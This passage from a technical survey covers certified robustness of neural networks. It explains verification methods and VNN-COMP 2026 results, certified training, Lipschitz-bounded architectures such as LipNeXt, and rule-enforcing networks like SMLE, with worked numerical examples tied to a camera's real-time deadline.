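Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sort neurons by their lower limit l and upper limit u. If l is at least 0, ReLU leaves the value unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Only neurons whose interval includes both signs need an approximation, and their method, Fast-Lin, encloses ReLU between two parallel lines:

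u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

In the example, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so each ReLU is at most 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the two upper lines gives x₁ − 0.3, because x₂ cancels. Since x₁ is at most 0.6, the two ReLUs add to at most 0.3, and the output is at least −0.05. This bound is tighter than −0.15, but it is still negative, so it is not a proof.

Branch-and-bound turns this into a complete method by splitting the undecided neurons into cases:

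- If z₁ is negative, its ReLU is 0. The other ReLU is at most 0.2, so the output is at least 0.05, which settles this case.
- If z₁ is positive, its ReLU equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. With the line for z₂, the bound is still −0.05, so this case needs another split.
  - If z₂ is negative, the two ReLUs add up to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at most 0.2.
  - If z₂ is positive, they add up to 2x₁ − 1, which is also at most 0.2.

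The output is at least 0.05 in every case, so the image is robust at a radius of 0.1. The exact limit is 0.125, but linear relaxation alone can certify radii only up to 0.083. Three cases were enough here, but k undecided neurons can require up to 2^k cases.

### From days to seconds

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early complete verifier, and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, which tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each.

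Fast-Lin is fast but inexact. On digit classifiers with 40 neurons, it was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, but it certified an average radius of 0.031 when the true average was 0.078. Its bounds also loosen with depth. The best attack needed a change about four times as large as the certified radius with two layers of 1,024 neurons, and nearly seven times as large with three. Weng and colleagues also proved that, when the attacker's limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within a factor of about ln n of the true distance for a network of n neurons, unless P = NP. A fast bound will therefore be loose on some networks.

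| Method | Type | Network | Hardware | Time per input or problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (2018) | Incomplete | 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | One processor core | 20.8 s |
| Fast-Lin (2018) | Incomplete | 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | One processor core | 0.156 s |
| Linear programming (2018) | Incomplete | 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | One processor core | 52.7 s |
| Fast-Lin (2018) | Incomplete | 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | One processor core | 1.12 s |
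| α,β-CROWN (2026) | Complete | ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | A10G GPU | Mostly 0.3 to 2.5 s |
| α,β-CROWN (2026) | Complete | CIFAR-100 classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | A10G GPU | Often about 19 s for a proof, about 1 s for an adversarial example |

The Fast-Lin times cover a search for the largest radius the method can certify, but a system with a fixed radius needs only one check. If the search tried ten radii, one check on the smaller network would take about 16 ms and fit into the camera's spare time.

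### What the 2026 competition showed

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every team's verifier on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems, with time limits ranging from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network. Even the shortest limit is a thousand times the camera's spare 20 ms. A correct answer earns the same points at any time within the limit, so designers have little reason to save milliseconds.

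The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems. It combines branch-and-bound with linear relaxation, adjusts the slopes of the relaxation's lines to tighten each bound, and processes many cases at once on a GPU. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

SuperSimple may be the most informative entry for a system with deadlines. This deliberately basic tool runs a gradient attack, tries linear relaxation and then stops. It solved 1,551 problems, finding 1,007 adversarial examples (85% as many as the winner) but only 544 proofs (27% as many), so it could not find most of the proofs without branch-and-bound. The contest makes simple methods look worse than they would on ordinary inputs. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems, the α,β-CROWN team had already removed every image that basic linear relaxation could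 certify, and SuperSimple proved nothing there.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some allowed changes to only one pixel. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it solved 123 of 200 problems, each within 100 seconds. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this set contains few adversarial examples that could expose a false proof. The closest match to the camera was a cut-down object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN solved 66 of its 72 problems, with an average time limit of five minutes per problem.

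Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid adversarial example, and α,β-CROWN gave one. They want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Training a network to pass a cheap check

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound. For each training image, certified training uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to compute a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class, then calculates the loss as if all those minimum leads occurred at once. Reducing this loss narrows the intervals, which makes a later interval check more likely to succeed.

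Early in training, the intervals are so wide that the certified loss is of little use. The original method therefore raised ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the training data, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one. Later work shortened this schedule. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still used 300 training runs per method and benchmark to find good settings.

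Accuracy also suffers. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of these methods, repeats a common criticism that IBP constrains the network more strongly as the radius grows. Newer methods relax the constraint. SABR computes intervals over a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole region, and MTL-IBP mixes the two kinds of loss:

α · (certified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss).

*TAPS* (2023) classifies methods such as SABR as unsound because their training loss is not a true upper bound. This does not weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier computes them after training.

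Ladner and colleagues give results for six seven-layer networks trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each image.

| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
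| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so certification at 8/255 means giving up more than 30 percentage points of clean accuracy. At 2/255, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the standard one's from 66.04% to 72.62%. The wide network may be more robust, but the verifier ran out of time before proving it.

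Kaulen and colleagues compared four training methods across the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, whereas earlier papers had mostly compared one setting per method. With careful tuning, the older methods did much better than their published results. At a radius of 8/255, all four methods performed similarly, which suggests that progress at this radius has stalled. At smaller radii, SABR was best for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. Many researchers in this field tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse, so published scores are probably too high.

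*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points to a different design, SortNet, which does particularly well at 8/255 because its structure limits how much it can magnify a change in the input.

The accuracies in the table depend on slow verification, and a network that α,β-CROWN can certify in minutes may fail an interval check. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports an extreme case in which an 18-layer network trained with SABR or MTL-IBP had almost no certified accuracy under IBP alone. The newer methods owe part of their gain in accuracy to a stronger verifier used after training. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to return to networks that take little computation to verify. When they cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the best trade-offs stayed the same, while the total verification time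 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### Which checks fit between two frames?

An interval check is the only one of these methods that reliably meets the camera's deadline. It takes about 20 ms when a pass takes 10 ms, which just fits, and about 4 ms when a pass takes 2 ms. Its running time is nearly the same for every image, so an attacker cannot slow it down. But it proves something useful only on networks trained for it, and the established networks of this kind are small classifiers for images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Using only interval checks would certify fewer frames than the table suggests, because the table includes proofs that took minutes. At 8/255, plain interval training is probably the sensible choice, because the newer methods gain little there.

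Linear relaxation may be fast enough to certify inputs as they arrive on networks with a few thousand neurons. An operator could run it only on frames that fail the interval check, and stop when time runs out. As with Counter-Attack, an attacker can still force the fallback.

Complete verification misses the deadline on every image classifier discussed here, usually by a factor of a hundred or more. The fastest proofs in the competition were for ACAS Xu, where the tool nnenum took 10 to 50 ms on a few problems using a 64-core machine, after the organisers subtracted 0.9 seconds of start-up time. But the ACAS Xu problems cover regions of flight situations that engineers know in advance, so they can prove those properties once, before the aircraft flies, even if it takes days. They can't prove robustness around a camera frame in advance, because the region to check depends on the frame.

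## How can one forward pass yield a guarantee?

Interval checks meet the camera's deadline but succeed mainly on small networks trained for them. A Lipschitz-bounded network, whose design limits how much it can magnify a change in its input, needs no separate check because one subtraction and one division convert the scores from an ordinary forward pass into a certified radius.

### The margin certificate

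A classifier F gives every class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. Its Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

holds for every image x and every change δ, with both lengths measured in L2. The margin M is the gap between the two highest scores. No change shorter than

R = M / (L√2)

can alter the answer. The proof takes three steps:

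1. Let v be the change in the scores. Its length ‖v‖ is at most L · ‖δ‖.
2. The lead of the winning class y over another class j changes by v_y − v_j. Since (v_y − v_j)² is never more than 2(v_y² + v_j²), the lead shrinks by at most √2 · ‖v‖.
3. The new lead is therefore at least M − √2 · L · ‖δ‖, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than R.

Suppose that L = 1 and the scores are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, so the margin is 0.30. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers the top score by 0.15 and raises the runner-up by 0.15, which is a change of length 0.30/√2, or 0.212. Because L = 1, the input must change by at least as much as the scores do, so the certified radius is also 0.212. Papers on these networks usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. This image is certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255.

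The four-pixel classifier has a single score whose sign decides the answer, so the formula needs no √2 and the radius is the score divided by L. L is 2, the Euclidean length of the weight vector (1, −1, 1, −1). The score of 0.2 therefore gives a radius of 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. For a deep network, R is only a lower bound on that distance, because the scores usually change more slowly than L allows.

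Brau and colleagues point out that randomized smoothing follows the same rule. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, and dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by this bound gives the usual radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Like an interval check, this check takes the same time for every image. The limit on forced flags is the same as for Counter-Attack, with R in place of the true distance. If the camera requires a radius of 0.1, an attacker limited to changes of 0.1 can't get the example image flagged, because its radius of 0.212 is more than twice 0.1.

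### Keeping the constant known

Every standard network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but after ordinary training nobody knows its value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an easy upper bound. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, the most that the matrix can stretch any input, and for ReLU it is 1. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, so a margin of 0.30 would certify the prediction only against extremely small perturbations.

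The product can also be much higher than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4. Designers avoid both problems with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect an input without changing its length. All their singular values are 1, so a stack of them has a constant of exactly 1.

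A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a known Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 photograph for which an ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2. That margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's constant must be above 100. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph.

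Designers can hold each layer at 1 through the loss, through a formula for the weights or through the optimiser. Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use the loss. They add the penalty

β/2 · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

which is zero only if the weight matrix W is orthogonal. This penalty competes with the classification loss, so the weights end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so, and the constant is only approximately 1.

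A parameterization avoids this competition. The optimiser adjusts free parameters θ, and a fixed formula turns them into a layer that always stays within the limit. In the table below, A stands for θ − θᵀ, and the last column is for a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across the image.

| Method | Layer built from θ | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | θ divided by its largest singular value | One convolution |
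| AOL | θ with each column divided by a factor computed from θᵀθ | One convolution |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Fourier transform, multiplication, inverse transform |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Fourier transform, multiplication, inverse transform |
| SOC | I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … | Up to 12 convolutions |
| SLL | x − 2θT⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b), with T a diagonal matrix | Two convolutions |

*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) introduced AOL, which rescales the columns of a weight matrix θ. For example, the matrix θ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) stretches an input by a factor of at most 1.62. θᵀθ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), whose absolute values add up to 2 and 3, so AOL divides the first column of θ by √2 and the second by √3. The largest singular value becomes 1 and the smaller becomes 0.41. Spectral normalization would divide the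 whole matrix by 1.62, which also makes the largest singular value 1 but makes the smaller one 0.38, so AOL's result is slightly closer to orthogonal.

*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) introduced SLL. For a single number x, with θ and T both 1 and no bias b, the layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x). Its slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x, so it never magnifies a change in x. Araujo and colleagues proved that the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any invertible diagonal matrix T such that T − θᵀθ has no negative eigenvalues. The same condition covers spectral normalization, AOL and orthogonal layers, which differ only in their choice of T.

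Manifold optimisation keeps the weight matrices orthogonal without computing them from a formula. Training starts from orthogonal matrices, and every optimiser step leads to another orthogonal matrix. LipNeXt, the largest network of this type, uses this approach.

### What engineers can store after training

θ is fixed after training, so engineers can compute the final weights once and store them. Spectral normalization and AOL then run as fast as an ordinary convolution of the same size. Cayley and BRO layers can also store their converted weights, but they process the frequencies of the image, so each layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse for every input.

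SOC needs the most computation at inference because it recomputes its series for each input, typically with 5 terms in training and 12 at inference. Merging the terms into one stored filter would help little, because applying a 3-by-3 filter ten times in a row covers 21 by 21 pixels, so the merged filter would be large. This problem affects only convolutions, since in a fully connected layer engineers can store the result of the series as a single matrix.

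Computing a separate bound around each input takes far longer than using a constant fixed in advance. Araujo and colleagues timed both approaches on the 10,000 validation images of TinyImageNet with four GPUs. Their largest SLL network, which uses a fixed constant, took 8 seconds (0.8 ms per image), while a method that computes local bounds took 41 minutes (246 ms per image).

### Training for wide margins

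A known constant doesn't guarantee useful radii. Halving all the scores leaves every answer unchanged but halves every radius. A bounded network can't widen its margins by scaling up its scores as an ordinary network can, so the loss has to reward wide margins directly.

Let M now be the lead of the correct class over the best other class, which is negative if the answer is wrong. The hinge loss for a target radius ε is

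max(0, L√2 · ε − M).

Assuming the top class is correct, the example scores give zero loss at a radius of 36/255, which requires a margin of 0.20. A radius of 72/255 requires a margin of 0.40, so the loss is 0.10 and training keeps pushing the scores apart.

GloRo, which Klas Leino and colleagues published in 2021, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is

(runner-up's score) + L√2 · ε.

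Training then applies cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, to all the classes, including the extra one. In the example, the extra class scores 0.80 at 36/255, below the top score of 0.90. At 72/255 it scores 1.00, above the top score, so the loss penalises the network for an answer that is correct but not certified.

EMMA extends this idea by setting the required lead separately for each competing class and image. Training then focuses more on maintaining the lead over close competitors and less on classes that were unlikely to be predicted.

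Prach and Lampert's loss for AOL subtracts a fixed offset from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying cross-entropy. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature certifies more images at large radii but lowers accuracy on clean ones. AOL's CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern, with 49.0% certified accuracy at radius 108/255 but only 71.6% accuracy on clean images.

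### Seven layers under the same training time

Larger networks and longer training both raise certified accuracy, so results from separate papers rarely show which layer is best. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven types of layer in the same convolutional network, with the same loss, optimiser and training time on one A100 GPU. They tried up to four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate for each.

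Besides AOL, Cayley, SOC and SLL, they tested BCOP and LOT, which build orthogonal convolutions in other ways, and CPL, which has the same structure as SLL but scales by the largest singular value. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 for the best model size of each method after 24 hours of training. Imagenette has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, here at 256 by 256 pixels. The training speeds, for medium-sized models on CIFAR-10, come from the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024).

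| Layer | Passes through the training data in 2 hours | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 367 | 61.5% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 94 | 61.5% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| CPL | 522 | 65.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| SLL | 353 | 62.8% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| SOC | 201 | 66.3% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.1% | 19.5% | 75.8% |
| LOT | 11 | 64.6% | 21.9% | – |

SOC and LOT are fairly slow to train but did well on the smaller images, so training speed did not decide the ranking. Prach and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can all do this, which helps keep the network from shrinking the differences between inputs. This can't be the whole explanation, because SLL's results were middling.

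The two Fourier-based layers, Cayley and LOT, need far more memory than the other five. At inference, the other five need about as much as ordinary convolutions, but Cayley and LOT store separate weights for each frequency. For a 3-by-3 filter on a 32-by-32 image, Cayley stores about 57 times as many numbers as an ordinary convolution, and LOT about 114 times as many. During training, the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory.

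Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when time is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when run time matters most, because these two add no run time to an ordinary convolution. If convolutions took up all of the camera detector's 10 ms, CPL would take about 20 ms and meet the 30 ms limit, while SOC could take 120 ms. AOL would stay at 10 ms, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about four percentage points lower than CPL's. The comparison measured batch throughput, so the latency for single frames could differ.

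### How LipNeXt trains orthogonal matrices

Most Lipschitz-bounded networks have had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones gained little. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters. They dropped orthogonal convolutions and the formulas that make weights orthogonal, the two parts of earlier designs that required the most computation.

Each training step updates an orthogonal matrix X as follows:

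1. The program computes the gradient and removes the part that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices.
2. The optimiser turns the rest into a small update Δ that is skew-symmetric, meaning that Δᵀ = −Δ.
3. The program replaces X with X · exp(Δ), where exp(Δ) = I + Δ + Δ²/2! + Δ³/3! + …

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. SOC also uses the exponential, but it applies the series to the weights themselves, which can be large, while LipNeXt applies it only to updates. Updates are usually so small that two to four terms beyond I are enough, and each update then needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

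Cutting the series short introduces small errors. In two dimensions, where exp(Δ) is a rotation, stopping after Δ²/2! for an angle of 0.03 radians stretches the matrix by about one part in ten million, and 10,000 such steps would add up to 0.1%. The program therefore resets X to the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data. At regular intervals it also undoes half of the movement from the last several steps, which steadies training. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just under one percentage point.

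### Shifting instead of convolving

An image network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues studied convolutions on a single channel, which is one of the parallel grids of numbers inside a network, with opposite edges of the grid joined. They proved that such a convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution then only shifts the grid and, if the entry is −1, flips the sign of every number in it.

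LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. Each block of the network does the following:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix.
3. It moves a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions.
4. It mixes the channels with another orthogonal matrix and adds a bias.
5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

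None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole stack has a constant of at most 1. The shifts take almost no computation, but removing them lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 67.4%, perhaps because the network then lost information about original positions.

### LipNeXt's results

Hu and colleagues trained with the EMMA loss. On CIFAR-10 they also tried adding images from a diffusion model to the training data.

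| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 512 million parameters, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

For ImageNet, LipNeXt used a separate 2-billion-parameter network for each of two radii, both trained without generated images. The network for radius 36/255 reached 41.2% certified accuracy and 57.0% clean accuracy, and the network for radius 1 reached 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean. The best earlier networks in the paper's comparison that also used no generated images certified 37.6% at radius 36/255 and 14.2% at radius 1. With generated images, one of those networks, BRONet, reached 40.7% at 36/255, half a point less than LipNeXt.

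One pass through ImageNet took 17.8 minutes for the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt network and 8.9 minutes for a 1-billion-parameter version, on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. Part of LipNeXt's speed comes from training with 16-bit numbers, which BRONet can't do because it uses Fourier transforms.

These times also give a rough estimate of the run time in use. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 17.8 minutes on eight GPUs comes to 6.7 ms of GPU time per image. A forward pass usually takes about a third of a training step, so the largest network probably takes 2 to 3 ms per image in large batches on an H100. A single frame could take longer, and a car's computer is probably slower, but the camera's 30 ms limit looks achievable.

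In a test with 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but took 16 times as many parameters. Making the network deeper helped only up to about 64 blocks.

### How much accuracy the guarantee costs

A radius of 36/255 is small. Changing 1,296 numbers by one brightness step each is enough to reach it, and that is less than 1% of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture. On CIFAR-10, changing every number in a picture by one step gives an L2 length of 55/255, which is outside the radius. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at 108/255, so it must be lower at the customary L2 limit of 0.5, which equals 127.5/255.

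On clean CIFAR-10 images, LipNeXt trained with generated data is nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. On ImageNet the gap is much larger. LipNeXt's clean accuracy there is 57.0%, ten points below that of the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues certified at radius 0.5, and preparing for radius 1 lowers it by another 16 points. The operator has to choose this trade-off before training.

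The certificate is a lower bound, so it also leaves some robustness uncounted. Araujo and colleagues certified 65.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255 with their largest SLL network, while 70.3% withstood AutoAttack. At radius 1, the figures were 27.3% and 39.4%. They later reported a fault in their code, and Hu and colleagues list 64.8% for the same network at 36/255, so the size of the gap between the certified and AutoAttack results is uncertain.

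Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that robustness requires larger networks and more data than ordinary training, and that Lipschitz-bounded networks tend to underfit, failing to learn even their training images well. LipNeXt's results suggest that data becomes the limit once the network is large enough. Without generated images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255. Generated images are therefore useful, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

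### What bounded networks cannot express

Part of the loss in accuracy might come from the activation functions. A network of ReLU layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, can't even represent the absolute value |x|. Many designs therefore use MaxMin, which sorts pairs of numbers in a vector and so preserves the vector's length.

Prach and Lampert (2023) proved in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that a network whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 cannot exactly represent a certain zigzag function if it uses MaxMin, ReLU or any other activation made of two straight pieces. The function takes one number, x. It rises with slope 1 up to x = −1/2, falls with slope −1 up to x = 1/2, and then rises with slope 1 again.

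The proof follows two inputs through the network. An absolute value gives the same result for two numbers at equal distances on either side of zero. The first absolute value that has any effect therefore removes a fixed share of the squared distance between such a pair of inputs, and no later layer can restore it. But the zigzag function preserves almost all of the distance between inputs that are far apart. It rises by 18 out of a possible 20 between −10 and 10, and by 198 out of 200 between −100 and 100. The other two-piece activations, including the one in LipNeXt, are combinations of an absolute value and a straight line, so the argument also covers them.

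Prach and Lampert's activation has three pieces and can represent any such function of one number. It certified slightly more images than MaxMin at 36/255 in seven of nine comparisons, but by at most about one point, so limited expressiveness is probably not the main reason for the lost accuracy. The limit on expressiveness also depends on the network's design. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, even when they use ReLU.

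The problem is much worse for L-infinity. The certified radius is M/(2L), with L also measured in L-infinity. Keeping L at 1 requires the absolute weights going into each neuron to add up to at most 1. Suppose a network must check whether d black-or-white pixels are all white. The average of the pixels is 1 if they are and 1 − 1/d if one is black, so the two cases differ by only 1/d and the certified radius is at most 1/(2d).

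In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved that no network of ordinary layers, whatever its size, can do better on this task. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the radius is at most 0.0006. Taking the minimum of the pixels instead separates the two cases by 1 and allows a radius of 0.5. SortNet, their design, therefore uses neurons that sort their inputs and can pick out the smallest or largest.

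### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, rely on attention. Each token represents a word or an image patch, and an attention layer replaces it with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens, so the layer's sensitivity grows with the size of its input.

No single constant limits how fast the output of even the simplest attention layer can change across all inputs. Suppose the layer receives two tokens with the values a and b. The second token's output is an average of a and b, weighted in proportion to exp(ab) and exp(b²). Near b = 0, this output changes a²/4 + 1/2 times as fast as b does. That factor is 25.5 for a = 10 and about 2,500 for a = 100. Pixels have a limited range, which keeps the factor finite for images, but the resulting bound can still be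 too large to certify a useful radius.

Researchers have tried replacing the products with squared distances between tokens, but the bound then gets worse as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer (2023) replaces every part of the transformer that lacks a Lipschitz constant, including the step that normalises each layer's values. Brau and colleagues consider such designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification, and know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt avoids the problem by having no attention layers, and takes its layout from LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz-bounded convolutional network.

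## How fast are networks built to obey a stated rule?

A property-enforcing network is built to satisfy a stated rule on every input the rule covers, including adversarial ones, and some designs add less than a millisecond per input. One such rule is a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the network can magnify a change in its input. Another is that the network must never report a red and a green light on the same signal. An answer can satisfy the rule and still be wrong, so this guarantee can't replace a certificate of robustness.

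### Rules that link inputs to outputs

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024), in *SMLE*, write such rules as implications:

for every input x, if Q(x) is true, then R(f(x)) is true.

In a rule of the form "if Q, then R", Q is a condition on the input and R is a condition on the output. In some rules Q is always true. For example, two labels must never occur together, or successive forecast values must not differ by more than a set amount. Other rules apply only to some inputs, such as a rule that the braking command must be at least 0.5 if an obstacle is less than 10 metres away.

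Local robustness is a different kind of property, because it compares the answers to two inputs. For one known image, it can be written as an implication: if an input lies within ε of this image, the answer must be "stop sign". Requiring it around every possible image would force the network to give all images the same answer, because a chain of changes smaller than ε connects any two images. Robustness is only wanted around the images that occur in use, and nobody has a complete list of those in advance. Francobaldi and Lombardi exclude local perturbations from SMLE for this reason.

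An attacker can still cause errors that the network's rule allows. If the rule forbids reporting red and green together, a perturbation can change a correct "red" to "green" without breaking the rule. If the rule says successive forecasts may differ by at most 2, an attacker can change forecasts of 10, 11, 12, 13 to 50, 51, 52, 53.

An attacker can also get around a rule that has a condition on the input by making that condition false. If the attacker changes the measured distance to an obstacle from 9 to 11 metres, the condition Q is no longer true and the braking rule no longer applies.

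### How SMLE builds in a rule

SMLE adds limits near the end of an ordinary network, which then works as follows:

1. The main part of the network, called the backbone, turns the input into a list of numbers z.
2. Two much simpler models give a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each of these numbers. The limits can be linear functions of the input or constants.
3. The network clips each number to its limits, computing max(l, min(u, z)).
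4. A linear layer turns the clipped numbers into the output.

The last layer always receives a point inside the box that the limits define, whatever the backbone computes, so a solver can check the rule without analysing the backbone. The solver looks for an input x that satisfies Q and a point in the box for x that together give an output that breaks R. For some kinds of rule this takes polynomial time, while the same check on an unrestricted deep network is NP-hard.

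If no such counterexample exists, the rule holds for every input. The check is conservative, because even if the solver finds a counterexample, the backbone may never produce that point and the network might still obey the rule. Constant limits make the check stricter still, because the box is the same for every input, so the output has to satisfy R even where Q is false.

Training combines this check with ordinary learning:

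1. The optimiser takes a normal gradient step.
2. A solver searches for a strong counterexample, meaning one whose output would have to move a long way to obey the rule.
3. A second solver makes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that fixes this counterexample and any others in a short stored list.
4. When learning has finished, the program repeats the search and the correction until it finds no more counterexamples or reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

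Suppose the backbone produces a single number z, with limits of 0 and 1. The output is 0.8z, and the rule forbids outputs above 0.5. The solver finds the counterexample z = 1, where the output is 0.8. The smallest correction lowers both the weight and the constant term by 0.15, which gives 0.65z − 0.15. This equals 0.5 at z = 1 and is lower for every other z between the limits. If an adversarial input later drives z to 40, clipping reduces it to 1 and the output is still 0.5.

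The correction is also unnecessary if the backbone never produces a z above 0.6. The original output then never exceeds 0.48, and changing the weights only reduces accuracy.

### SMLE's benchmarks

Francobaldi and Lombardi compared SMLE with two simpler approaches. One corrects the training labels so that they obey the rule, then trains an ordinary network. The other leaves the network unchanged and uses a solver to correct each output at inference time. The tests covered nine artificial regression tasks, 25 time series and five datasets in which each item can have several labels.

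Correcting only the training labels did not guarantee that networks would obey the rule. On the artificial tasks, the resulting networks broke it on more than 50% of test inputs in the worst cases, while SMLE never did. The ordinary networks sometimes appeared more accurate than any rule-abiding model could be, but only because they broke the rule.

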